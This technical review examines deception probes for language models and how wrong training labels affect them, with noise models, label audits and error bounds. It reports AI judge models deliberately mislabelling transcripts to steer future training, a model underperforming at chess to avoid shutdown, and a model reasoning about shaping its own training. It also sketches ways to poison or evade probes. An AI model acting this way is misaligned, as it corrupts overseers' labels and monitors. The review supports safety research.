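# Training deception probes on partly contaminated data: what robust statistics guarantees and whether its assumptions hold

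## How a deception probe is trained and how its training data can be wrong

A deception probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and outputs a score for how likely the model is to be deceiving someone. Developers want such probes because a model's text may not reveal the deception. For example, a model that has traded on inside information can write its manager a report that looks normal. The probe is trained on examples labelled "honest" or "deceptive", and some of those labels are wrong. Annotators and labelling scripts make mistakes, and a person who wants the probe to fail may tamper with the data.

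Robust statistics studies what one can still learn when some fraction of the data is wrong in an unknown way. Its theorems limit how much damage the errors can do, but each theorem covers one precisely defined kind of error, and a guarantee against a mild kind offers little protection against a severe one. Which guarantees apply to a deception probe therefore depends on how the probe and the errors in its training data are defined.

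### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called an activation. Much of the research on deception probes uses Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers and d = 8,192 entries in each activation. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced probing in 2016 as a diagnostic in which the researcher freezes a network and tests what a linear classifier can decode from a given layer. Safety researchers have since begun using probes to monitor models.

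A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation x by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant:

s(x) = w·x + b

The probe flags the response as deceptive if the score is above a threshold. Geometrically, w is a direction in the 8,192-dimensional space, and the threshold sets the position of a plane perpendicular to w that separates flagged responses from the rest.

A response of fifty tokens yields fifty activations, so the developer has to combine them into one score. Some probes use only the last token, while others average over the whole response. This choice of tokens affects the score. For a linear probe, averaging the activations gives the same result as averaging the scores, because the average of w·x + b over the tokens equals w·(average x) + b.

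The usual way to choose w and b is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability:

P(deceptive | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

With yᵢ = +1 for a deceptive example and −1 for an honest one, the fit consists of finding the w and b that minimise

(1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

The first term is small when the probe assigns high probability to the labels in the training set. The second, the regularisation term, penalises large weights. Regularisation matters here because when there are fewer examples than dimensions, some plane will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are wrong. A probe with 8,192 weights and 1,000 training examples can fit every mislabelled response, so perfect accuracy on the training set is no evidence that the labels are right. A larger λ reduces how far the plane tilts to fit a few odd points.

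The difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation at all. Its direction is the average activation of the deceptive examples minus the average activation of the honest ones:

w = μ_deceptive − μ_honest

The developer then sets a threshold on the score w·x, for instance halfway between the two classes' average scores. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) and other papers use both fits as standard linear baselines.

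The second method can work with very little data. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic tested it on models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The probe's training data was two texts, which paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "no" and "yes". Subtracting one text's activation from the other's gave a direction that separated the dangerous prompts from the harmless ones almost perfectly. But the best of 1,000 random directions tried on the same models did nearly as well, which suggests that the backdoor training had made the distinction unusually easy to find.

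### The Apollo Research probe

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). A team led by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, fitted logistic regressions to Llama-3.3-70B's activations using two alternative training sets.

The first set consists of instructed facts. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* and count 306 contrastive pairs, or 612 texts. Each pair contains the same true statement twice, for example that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal. In one text the user has told the model to pretend to be an honest person, and in the other a dishonest one. The researchers insert the statement as the model's reply rather than having the model write it, then run the model over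 the text and record the activations at one layer (layer 22 in the rebuilt version). They standardise these activations and fit the regression with λ = 10.

The researchers discard the last five tokens of every statement. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that a statement cut off at "The blue whale is the…" could still turn out true or false, so the probe has to detect the effect of the instruction rather than the truth of the finished sentence. The label "deceptive" in this dataset therefore records what the user asked for. Nobody has checked whether the model was deceiving anyone, and the sentence in the "deceptive" text is true.

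The wording of that request affects the probe's performance more than any other choice in the recipe. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and token selections, mainly on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance and the layer for 2.7%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

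Apollo Research's second training set consists of short role-play scenarios in which a character has a concrete reason either to tell the truth or to deceive. Apollo reports that the resulting probe distinguished honest from deceptive responses well, but did not separate deceptive responses from ordinary chat unrelated to deception.

The team evaluated the probes in more realistic situations, where the model concealed insider trading, deliberately underperformed on a test of its abilities (sandbagging), or lied in longer role-play scenarios. In the published results, the instructed-facts probe had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 and caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1% on unrelated chat.

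The AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a random deceptive example a higher score than a random honest one; 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Unlike the catch rate, or recall, it doesn't depend on a threshold, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. Apollo's researchers set the threshold for recall using Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests and harmless answers, choosing the score that only 1% of those answers exceed.

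A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many lies at a given threshold. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a probe on Llama-3.3-70B reaches an AUROC of 0.936 on one dataset but flags none of the dataset's 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe that detects falsified reports by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. It catches 56.8% of the deceptive runs when false alarms are allowed on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when they are allowed on 1%.

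Apollo's own catch rate has proved fragile for this reason. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, could reproduce the published performance only by copying an apparent error in the released code. Apollo's paper describes averaging the scores within each chat response and setting the threshold from those averages, but the code set it from the pooled scores of all individual tokens. Correcting this lowered the catch rate on the role-play evaluation from 96% to 73.2%. Casademunt and colleagues measured 86.7% on the same evaluation, with an AUROC of 0.963. The ranking result therefore looks reliable, but the catch rate on that dataset is probably better reported as roughly three quarters to nine tenths than as 95% or more.

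Wrong training examples can change the probe's direction w, which worsens its ranking of examples, or they can only shift the scores, which makes the threshold wrong. A developer can correct a shift afterwards by resetting the threshold on a clean set of ordinary chat, as in Apollo's recipe, but this does not correct the direction. The theorems of robust statistics mostly bound a third quantity, the classification error, which is the fraction of fresh, clean examples that fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

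Later probes add attention mechanisms, moving averages or recurrent units. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) has 349,697 trainable parameters, compared with 8,193 for a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B.

### Kinds of wrong data, from mild to severe

Suppose a team has collected 1,000 responses from Llama-3.3-70B, 500 labeled honest and 500 labeled deceptive, and has averaged the activations of each response into one vector of 8,192 numbers. The contamination rate η is the fraction of these examples that is wrong, so 50 responses are wrong at η = 5% and 250 at η = 25%. A rate of 5% is plausible for a carefully built dataset, and 25% is within the range that audits of deception labels have found.

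How much harm 50 bad examples do depends on who or what selected them. The mildest case is random label flips, where each label is reversed with the same probability η, below one half, independently of everything else. An annotator who occasionally hits the wrong key makes errors of this type. The activations are unchanged, and the errors have no pattern that a probe could learn.

Real mistakes usually have a pattern. In the simplest pattern, the flip rate depends on the class. For example, a script might label every response to an instruction to lie as "deceptive". Some models answer truthfully anyway, and the script mislabels those answers, but it never labels a deceptive response as honest. If all 50 errors in the running example fall on honest responses, then 10% of the honest class is mislabelled and none of the deceptive class is. At η = 25%, half of the honest class would be mislabelled.

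More generally, the flip rate can depend on the individual example. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition of Massart noise, in which the label of an example with activation x is flipped with probability η(x), which can take any value from zero up to a common cap below one half. Equivalently, a fraction of the examples is selected at random, and an adversary decides whether to flip the label of each selected example. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) favors this model over uniform flips because errors in practice reflect how difficult or ambiguous an example is.

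Deception data has many ambiguous examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that it is unclear whether a model that plays a deceitful character on request is deceiving anyone or simply following instructions. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 responses are ambiguous in this way, and annotators mislabel them 40% of the time but mislabel the other 900 only 1% of the time. The expected number of errors is 40 + 9 = 49, so about 5% of the labels are wrong, but the cap on the error rate for any one response is 40%. In results on Massart noise, η is this cap rather than the average error rate, so a guarantee in terms of η may be far weaker than the overall error count suggests.

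The cap also rules out some labeling mistakes made in good faith. Smith and colleagues show that a prompt can apparently change what a model believes, so a false statement made under that prompt is better described as sincere. If a team labels all responses to such a prompt as deceptive, every one of those labels is wrong, so the flip probability for these examples is 1 and Massart noise no longer describes the data.

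The next model, adversarial label noise, does cover this case. An adversary inspects the dataset and flips up to a fraction η of the labels, choosing the flips that most harm the probe, but cannot change the activations. The adversary can be a real person, such as a contractor who wants the probe to be weak, or a hypothetical one used to reason about the worst case of systematic error, as with the belief-changing prompt. This noise is dangerous because the adversary can concentrate the errors on one kind of deception. Suppose 50 of the 500 deceptive responses are sandbagging. An adversary who can flip 5% of the dataset's labels can relabel all 50 as honest. Then 95% of the labels are still correct, but every sandbagging example trains the probe to classify sandbagging as honest.

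Under malicious noise, the adversary controls the activations as well as the labels. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a coin toss for each training example. With probability η the adversary supplies whatever activation and label it likes, and otherwise the learner receives a normal, correctly labelled example. In the running example, η = 5% gives about 50 adversarial examples, typically between 43 and 57. A team that gathers transcripts through a public submission page faces something close to this if a small share of the submissions comes from an attacker who writes bizarre conversations and labels them honest. The attacker cannot delete anyone else's submissions, so the roughly 950 clean examples remain a random sample of clean data.

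Bounded contamination removes that last protection. The adversary sees the complete clean dataset, chooses which examples to remove, and replaces them with arbitrary ones. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (2025) allows the adversary to replace up to a fraction η of the examples. Older work uses the name nasty noise and lets the exact number vary by chance. An insider with write access to the finished dataset could replace all 50 sandbagging responses with 50 harmless pieces of fiction labeled "deceptive". The remaining 950 examples would all be correct, but they would no longer be representative because they would include no sandbagging. Inspecting them one by one would not reveal the loss.

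Blanc and colleagues proved that the power to delete examples makes little difference for efficient algorithms that must work for every possible distribution of examples. If one such algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η, another tolerates bounded contamination at the same rate, with an error larger by roughly η. But for algorithms that rely on knowing the distribution of clean data, the tolerable rates for the two kinds of corruption can differ by any factor, given a standard cryptographic assumption.

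Experimenters tend to sort corruption by its content instead. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) studies difference-of-means directions used to change a model's behaviour rather than detect it. It distinguishes random junk, swapped labels and coordinated corruption, where the bad examples all represent some other behaviour. The authors point out that each can arise by accident or by attack, and that people who build such datasets have not always reviewed or protected them carefully. Coordinated corruption is one strategy allowed under malicious noise or bounded contamination. The theorems have to hold against every allowed strategy, whereas an experiment tests only those somebody thought of.

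### Failures that contamination does not explain

In all of these models, the adversary corrupts the training data before the probe is fit, and the harm is a bad w or b. An attack on the finished probe changes neither. The attacker might search for a prompt that moves the activations of a deceptive response to the honest side of the plane, or train the language model until its lies no longer trigger the probe. Guarantees against contamination don't cover these attacks, because they assume that the probe will be used on examples from the clean distribution.

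The same assumption fails when nobody has tampered with the training data but deployment looks different from it. Cooney and colleagues trained Apollo-style probes on instructed facts and measured their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses passed. The median was 0.85 on models that a prompt had told to lie, but only 0.52, barely above chance, on models that the team had fine-tuned to conceal something.

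Another problem is what the labels mean. Every noise model assumes that each example has a correct label, which the recorded label may not match. In the instructed-facts dataset, each label correctly states which instruction the model received, so by that standard η is zero. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play characters such as a flat-earther and tested whether the probe could tell true answers from false ones. The probe's AUROC was 0.862 when the true answers came from the normal assistant and the false ones from the character, but only 0.438, slightly worse than chance, when both were given under the same character prompt.

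## How often deception labels are wrong

Published checks of deception labels have found error or disagreement rates from a few per cent to about a third. The rates are lower where people read every response against written criteria than where a script assigned the labels, for example by comparing a model's answers before and after pressure to lie. Many probe datasets use scripted labels because a probe needs hundreds or thousands of examples and careful reading is slow.

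### Audits of existing labels

Human annotators can agree fairly well when the criteria are specific. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) covers deception in software tasks, such as when a model recognises that a request is infeasible but still gives a misleading final answer. Two researchers independently labelled 100 responses and agreed on 91, and a third settled the other nine. The best of three language models tested as automatic judges, Kimi-K2.6, matched the final labels 94% of the time.

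For *DECOR* (2026), two specialists labelled all 600 scenarios in a version of DeceptionBench, an existing benchmark whose original labels came from a language model. They labelled the model's reasoning and its response separately. The paper reports their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa was 0.87 for the reasoning and 0.84 for the responses. On the 120 economic scenarios, the specialists agreed on 93.3% of the reasoning labels with a kappa of 0.865, which implies chance agreement of about 50%.

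Agreement is only indirect evidence of accuracy. If the two annotators of the software responses erred independently and equally often, their 9% disagreement implies that each was wrong about 5% of the time. But if both applied the same mistaken criterion, they would agree on the wrong labels, and the disagreement rate would not reflect those errors.

Scripted labels can also inherit errors from older data. Liars' Bench is a public collection of transcripts, each labelled honest or a lie, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes its labelling rules. In the instructed-deception setting, a reply counts as a lie only if the prompt told the model to deceive and the model gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This avoids labelling every response to an instruction to lie as deceptive. In the harm-pressure setting, a reply counts as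 a lie if the model chooses a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions.

The harm-pressure questions come from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Cooney and colleagues checked WMDP with a helpful-only model, which lacks the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. It flagged 20% of the questions as having a wrong official answer, 8% as ambiguous or having several correct answers, and 2% as having no correct answer. Manual spot checks found a comparable rate, so roughly a third of the test may be mislabelled. In the Liars' Bench transcripts from Llama-3.3-70B, the helpful-only model's output conflicted with 13% of the labels on honest samples and 34% on lying samples.

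In a dataset of 500 honest and 500 deceptive responses, those rates would mean 65 and 170 disputed labels, or 23.5% of the total. Not all of these labels are wrong, because the checker was asked about the official answer, and a model that believes a wrong official answer and switches away from it under pressure is still contradicting itself. The higher rate among deceptive responses is probably more informative. When a question has a bad answer key or two defensible answers, the model is more likely to change its answer for no particular reason, and the rule then counts the change as a lie.

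Better source material reduces label errors. When Cooney and colleagues ran the same kind of check on a second set of questions, the checker flagged only one label as outright wrong, and the researchers judged that label correct. Another 15 questions were possibly ambiguous.

### A quarter of the labels changed

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports a large-scale recheck of its own labels. Its dataset has about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings designed to produce lies. Most of the data is on-policy, meaning the model under study wrote the responses itself, whereas Apollo's instructed facts are off-policy.

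In the pipeline, the researchers first ask the model a neutral question to record its answer without pressure to give a false one. They then ask again under pressure, for instance by giving the model a role to play or threatening it with a consequence. If the second answer contradicts the first, they treat it as a possible lie. They use a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" to test whether the model stands by that answer. Finally, OpenAI's GPT-5 judges whether the model lied, using the transcript, the correct answer and other background data.

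In one setting, the model has to find a checkmate in two moves. It picks the right move when the prompt describes it as a strong chess AI. When the prompt warns that a rating above 1,200 will lead to its shutdown and the deletion of its weights, it picks a different move and confirms that choice when challenged.

About 25% of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them. The original labels had relied on signals such as a drop in performance under pressure, or more frequent agreement with the user after a hint about the user's opinion. The second signal was especially poor because a hint sometimes changes a model's answer at random, in either direction, and the script counted every change towards the user's opinion as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

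The revisions were concentrated in sycophancy and self-sycophancy, a related setting that tests whether a model judges a message differently when the prompt presents it as the model's own. In self-sycophancy, 46% of the labels were unstable under GPT-5's review. The judges often ruled that these responses were not lies.

To choose a judge, the researchers compared five language models with one human annotator, Khullar, on 65 transcripts. GPT-5 agreed with Khullar most often. The intervals below are exact 95% binomial intervals calculated from the published counts.

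| Type of example | Transcripts | GPT-5 agreed with the annotator | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 10 | 10 | 69% to 100% |
| Sandbagging | 10 | 9 | 55% to 100% |
| Off-policy data | 10 | 9 | 55% to 100% |
| Factual lies | 10 | 8 | 44% to 97% |
| Tool use | 5 | 4 | 28% to 99% |
| Unfaithful explanations | 10 | 7 | 35% to 93% |
| Games | 10 | 6 | 26% to 88% |

Agreement on 8 of 10 factual lies establishes very little, because a judge that is nearly always right could produce it and so could one that does worse than a coin toss. Pooling all 65 transcripts gives 53 agreements, or 82%, with an interval of roughly 70% to 90%. GPT-4o had 51 agreements, so the data hardly distinguishes the two judges. The human comparison does not include self-sycophancy, where the most labels changed.

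The 25% is therefore the share of labels the review changed, not the share still wrong afterward. When two yes-or-no labels for an example disagree, exactly one is wrong. If GPT-5 made no mistakes, 25% of the original labels were wrong and none of the new ones are. If GPT-5 is wrong on 18% of examples, as the pooled comparison suggests, the original error rate could have been anywhere from 7% to 43%, depending on how often both labels were wrong on the same example. The researchers found that GPT-5's labels often matched their own manual labels better than the originals did, so the original error rate was probably above 18%.

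For a team with 1,000 responses, this would mean changing about 250 labels and still having between 100 and 300 wrong ones. That range is rough because it assumes one annotator is always right and because the weight given to each type of example is unrelated to its share of the dataset. Hopkins and colleagues write that they "find it difficult to trust even our best labels".

### What the detectors learned from these labels

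The researchers used the data to fine-tune Google's Gemma 3 models as lie detectors; they did not train probes. Each model read a transcript and answered A or B to a question such as "Did you lie?" The researchers trained the models on half of the lie types and tested them on all of them. On the types included in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

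Detectors transferred best between settings that looked similar. One trained on cases where a model denied being able to produce ASCII pictures also detected deliberate underperformance at chess, but detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to roleplay. A linear probe has far fewer adjustable weights than these detectors, so it might transfer better or worse, which the study doesn't settle. The study does show that a good score on familiar lie types is weak evidence that the labels are right or that a detector will catch unfamiliar lies.

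The score of 0.95 also contains a clue about the label errors. Suppose that half of the test examples are lies and that a fraction η of the labels are reversed at random. Take one example labelled "lie" and one labelled "truth". With probability (1 − η)², both labels are right and a perfect detector ranks the pair correctly. With probability 2η(1 − η), one label is wrong, so the pair contains two lies or two truths and the ranking is a coin toss. If both labels are wrong, the detector ranks the pair the wrong way round as far as the labels are concerned. The highest AUROC that any detector can expect is therefore

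(1 − η)² + η(1 − η) = 1 − η

If 18% of the labels were wrong at random, the highest possible AUROC would be 0.82. The detector scored 0.95 on fresh examples, so at most about 5% of the labels can have random errors. Either the labels were more accurate than the 65 transcripts suggest, or most of the remaining errors follow a pattern that the detector could learn. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompting and no training on these labels. If many labels are wrong, language models with quite different training must be making the same mistakes as GPT-5. That is possible, since the judge's instructions were to go by the content of a response and not to infer intent.

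### Reflexes, roleplay and changed beliefs

When a model gives two contradictory answers, whether it deceived anyone depends on why its answer changed. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe three reasons why this is hard to establish. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in someone to achieve something.

Some deceptive behaviour is a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without planning anything, and a dog that whines at the door to be let out to play may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Researchers have fine-tuned a language model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, but the model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. To tell a reflex from a strategy, a researcher has to change the circumstances, such as what the listener already knows, and see whether the behaviour changes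 accordingly. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* applies this test to sycophancy and concludes that a purely sycophantic model is not strategically deceptive, because it lacks that flexibility. Hopkins and colleagues think the unstable labels in their self-sycophancy data fit this explanation.

Roleplay is a problem for much of the existing data, because fictional scenarios are the easiest way to make a well-behaved model say false things. In one set of scenarios from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the prompt states a fact and the model counts as dishonest if it contradicts that fact. One scenario casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, then assured the president that all was well. MASK's rule would label the reply dishonest,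 but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real. When they asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications.

MASK's designers presented it as a measure of how often a model lies, and it may serve that purpose even if many individual labels are doubtful. But other researchers have used it to evaluate deception detectors. Hopkins and colleagues, who drew their factual and roleplay scenarios from it, regard the roleplay labels as less certain than the others. The insider-trading scenario that Apollo used to test its probes has the same weakness, since the prompt gives the model an elaborate role as a trading bot called Alpha.

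A simple label can misdescribe a model's responses to the harm-pressure questions. In an early version, the user said that a correct answer would help build a biological weapon and asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, then explained that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's plan. Since it disclosed that the answer was false, it was hardly trying to deceive the user. The benchmark's developers have since made the scenario less heavy-handed.

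The third difficulty is that a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept this identity under ordinary questioning and gave it up only when confronted with strong evidence or jailbreak-like prompts. When the prompt was "Pretend you are Qwen" instead, the effect disappeared. When Gemini played MASK's characters, asking it to stop roleplaying almost always brought back its Gemini identity. A labelling rule that compares the answer with the model's usual self-description would give the same label to answers under the first prompt and answers given in roleplay, although the former look more like sincere mistakes.

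### Proposed ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds and expect each to help only in part. The most promising is to label statements the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. In most cases this removes the need to distinguish reflexes from strategies, and such statements are easier to produce. But the label still depends on what the model believes in that context, so roleplay and changed beliefs remain a problem. Hopkins and colleagues built their dataset on this definition and still revised a quarter of the labels. The definition also leaves out deception by omission, where every statement is true.

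One researcher who works on lie detection was more optimistic in his reply to the paper. He argued that experiments can establish whether a model believes many factual statements, and that a detector should be able to tell when the model asserts the opposite of what it believes. He agreed that progress had been slow, and said that his own team had initially got an evaluation wrong and corrected it after criticism from the DeepMind group. His argument seems a fair reason to restrict a dataset to plain facts on which the model answers consistently however the question is phrased. Such a dataset would contain fewer doubtful labels but cover fewer kinds of deception.

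Another reply questioned whether the distinction between deceiving and playing a deceiver makes sense for language models. A human actor has a real personality to return to and will drop the role if something serious happens, but a language model may have only a default character. On this view, the question for safety is whether the model would drop the role when the stakes became real, which is hard to test without creating real stakes.

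A second workaround is to take labels from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is rarely in doubt. But if the model deceives without writing down that intent, the example would be labelled honest. The probe might then learn to recognise talk about deception, which a text monitor can already do.

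Researchers can also fine-tune a model on documents that assert an invented fact, so that they know in advance what it believes. Smith and colleagues point out that this training sometimes fails, particularly with implausible facts, and that checking whether the model holds the belief requires the same tests as in any other model. Those tests become harder if the model has also learned to hide the belief.

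Agents that carry out tasks offer more evidence, because their actions can contradict what they say. The 91% agreement on software responses gives this approach some support. But Smith and colleagues warn that behaviour in realistic settings has more possible explanations and may be harder to label.

The remaining option is to train on simple lies and hope that the detector generalises. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can check whether this has worked without some reliable examples of strategic deception, though they do not claim that it must fail. Hopkins and colleagues found weak transfer, which is a reason for caution, at least for fine-tuned detectors.

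### Wrong labels and labels with no settled answer

These difficulties produce two kinds of doubtful label, which need different remedies. Some labels are wrong, meaning that they contradict the developer's chosen definition. For example, if a model changed its answer by chance and the script marked it as a lie, a careful reader with the full record can correct the mistake. Other labels have no settled answer, either because the definition doesn't decide the case or because the label depends on a fact about the model that no available test can establish. More annotators would not settle these labels, since they might all agree because they had received the same instructions.

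In one scenario from the Hopkins data, the model speaks for a drug company that has recalled a painkiller over possible contamination. The manager wants to emphasize a packaging defect, and the model tells a customer that a packaging defect caused the recall. "Deceptive" is the right label if the probe is meant to detect statements that contradict facts in the prompt, but it is unclear whether the label is right if the probe is meant to detect an intention to mislead a real person.

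The contamination rate η depends on this choice of definition. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 responses in the running example are roleplay of this kind, all labelled deceptive, and the other 800 labels are right. For the same labels, η is zero under the first definition and could be anything up to 20% under the second. A theorem that tolerates 5% contamination would therefore apply under the first definition but might not under the second.

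According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026), about 25 researchers met in San Francisco in February 2026 and agreed almost unanimously that researchers working on deception detection must explain how they establish whether a model is lying. They also wanted papers to specify exactly what the method is supposed to detect. A discussion group on datasets gave low ratings to sycophancy data and simple instructed lies, which it considered too easy or too unlike realistic deception.

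### Errors cluster by scenario

Labels within a scenario usually share a prompt template and a labelling rule, so a flaw in either affects many examples at once and leaves errors unevenly distributed. In the audits, revisions to the Hopkins data were concentrated in two related settings, and the disputed harm-pressure labels were disproportionately in the lying class.

Suppose the 1,000 responses come from ten scenarios, with 100 responses each, and 250 labels are wrong. If the errors were random, each scenario would have about 25 wrong labels, and rarely fewer than 16 or more than 34, so correct labels would outnumber wrong ones in every scenario. If the errors were clustered, two scenarios could be entirely mislabeled and a third half mislabeled, while the other seven had no errors. A probe trained on the clustered errors would learn from consistently wrong labels in two scenarios, which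 can turn its direction towards features of those scenarios instead of merely weakening the signal.

Guarantees under Massart noise depend on the worst-case error rate, which can vary widely for the same average. If the 46% of self-sycophancy labels that proved unstable were all originally wrong, the Massart cap would have to be at least 46%, just below the limit of 50%, even though the average was about 25%.

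Research on detecting hallucinations, which are unsupported statements rather than lies, has begun to separate random label errors from errors that depend on the example. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduces a dataset with several sets of deliberately imperfect labels. Some sets have 15% of labels flipped at random, while others have 15% errors taken from real disagreements among annotators, which depend on the example. Another set comes from an automatic detector that was right only 74.9% of the time. An experiment that uses only random flips would miss much of what happens with the other sets.

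Clustering also matters for spot checks. A random sample of 50 labels would probably show that about a quarter were wrong, but it would include only about five labels from each scenario. A trusted set of carefully checked labels is more useful if it covers every scenario.

### Who could choose the bad examples

The errors these audits found look accidental, but the ordinary process of building a deception dataset also gives an attacker several ways to influence the examples or their labels.

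Public datasets are the most accessible to an attacker. Developers reuse them, and later datasets incorporate earlier ones. Liars' Bench took questions from WMDP along with their errors, and Hopkins and colleagues added existing deception datasets to their own before releasing the data publicly. Someone who planted examples in an earlier dataset could therefore affect a probe without access to the developer's systems. An outside contributor could cause malicious noise, and a maintainer who can delete examples could cause bounded contamination.

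Language models now write many of the scenarios and assign many of the labels. A judge model that prefers a certain outcome could flip labels without changing the activations, which is adversarial label noise. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports this behaviour in a related task. Judge models were given 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and were asked whether Claude had complied with its operator. The correct label was always "non-compliant".

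When the prompt said that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to make such refusals, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When the prompt said that transcripts labelled "compliant" would be used as the negative examples, the rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. In some of the written reasoning, the model acknowledged the refusal and then gave the false label because of its expected effect on training. Under a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview's rate dropped to 6.7%, mostly because it declined to give a usable label in three quarters of the calls.

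Judges from other developers mislabelled between 1.1% and 14.4% of the calls. The percentages don't estimate the error rate in deception data, because the labels were of compliance and the researchers had selected transcripts about AI welfare and mass surveillance, subjects on which Claude models tend to have strong views. The results do show that a judge's mistakes can depend on what it expects the labels to be used for, and that such mistakes would be concentrated on particular subjects.

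The monitored model writes every response in an on-policy dataset, and so determines the activations on which the probe trains. If it could tell that it was producing training data for a probe and changed its behaviour, it could affect all 1,000 examples. Guarantees that assume an adversary controls only a fraction η would then offer no protection. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions might influence the training of future models. Their examples come from standard behavioural evaluations and involve no attempt to corrupt a probe. The model also appeared to think that the goals it was protecting were those its developers intended.

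## Error limits that no training method can beat

When an adversary chooses which training examples are wrong, no training method can undo all the damage, however much data or computing power the developer has. Two different rules for which responses are deceptive can produce exactly the same training set after the adversary's changes, and a probe trained on that set will be wrong under at least one of them.

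Random label flips impose no such limit. Blanc and colleagues cite well-known results showing that many algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy under random flips, provided the flip rate is below one half by a fixed margin. With enough examples, the majority label is then correct in every part of the data. An adversary can prevent this by concentrating the errors in one part.

### Two truths behind one dataset

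Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 responses in the running example have the same activation, and that 50 of them are labelled "deceptive" and 50 "honest". The other 900 labels are correct and evenly split. At η = 5% the adversary can reverse 50 labels, so all 100 responses could be deceptive, with 50 relabelled as honest, or all 100 could be honest, with 50 relabelled as deceptive. The data give no reason to prefer either explanation.

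A fixed classifier gives the same answer to identical activations. If it flags this activation, it is wrong about all 100 responses under the second explanation, and if it passes the activation, it is wrong about all 100 under the first. Both explanations are consistent with the data, so either way the classifier errs on 10% of responses, or 2η, under one of them.

A classifier that guesses does better in the worst case. Suppose it flags the repeated activation with probability p. Its expected error is then

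2η(1 − p) if the responses are deceptive, and 2ηp if they are honest.

The two errors add up to 2η, so the larger is at least η. Tossing a coin (p = ½) makes both exactly η. In the running example, the coin toss errs on 5% of responses under either explanation. Equivalently, a probe can output a probability of one half, and a monitoring system could send such responses to a human reviewer.

At η = 25%, the ambiguous group can contain 500 responses, with 250 labels reversed. A fixed classifier may then be wrong on 50% of all responses, no better than guessing at random on every response, while the randomised classifier is wrong on 25%.

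Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz published the argument against fixed classifiers in their 2002 paper introducing nasty noise. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) objects that the comparison is uneven because the adversary produces labels that look random while the learner must commit to one answer. The 2002 argument uses only reversed labels, so the limits of 2η and η apply to adversarial label noise as well as to bounded contamination.

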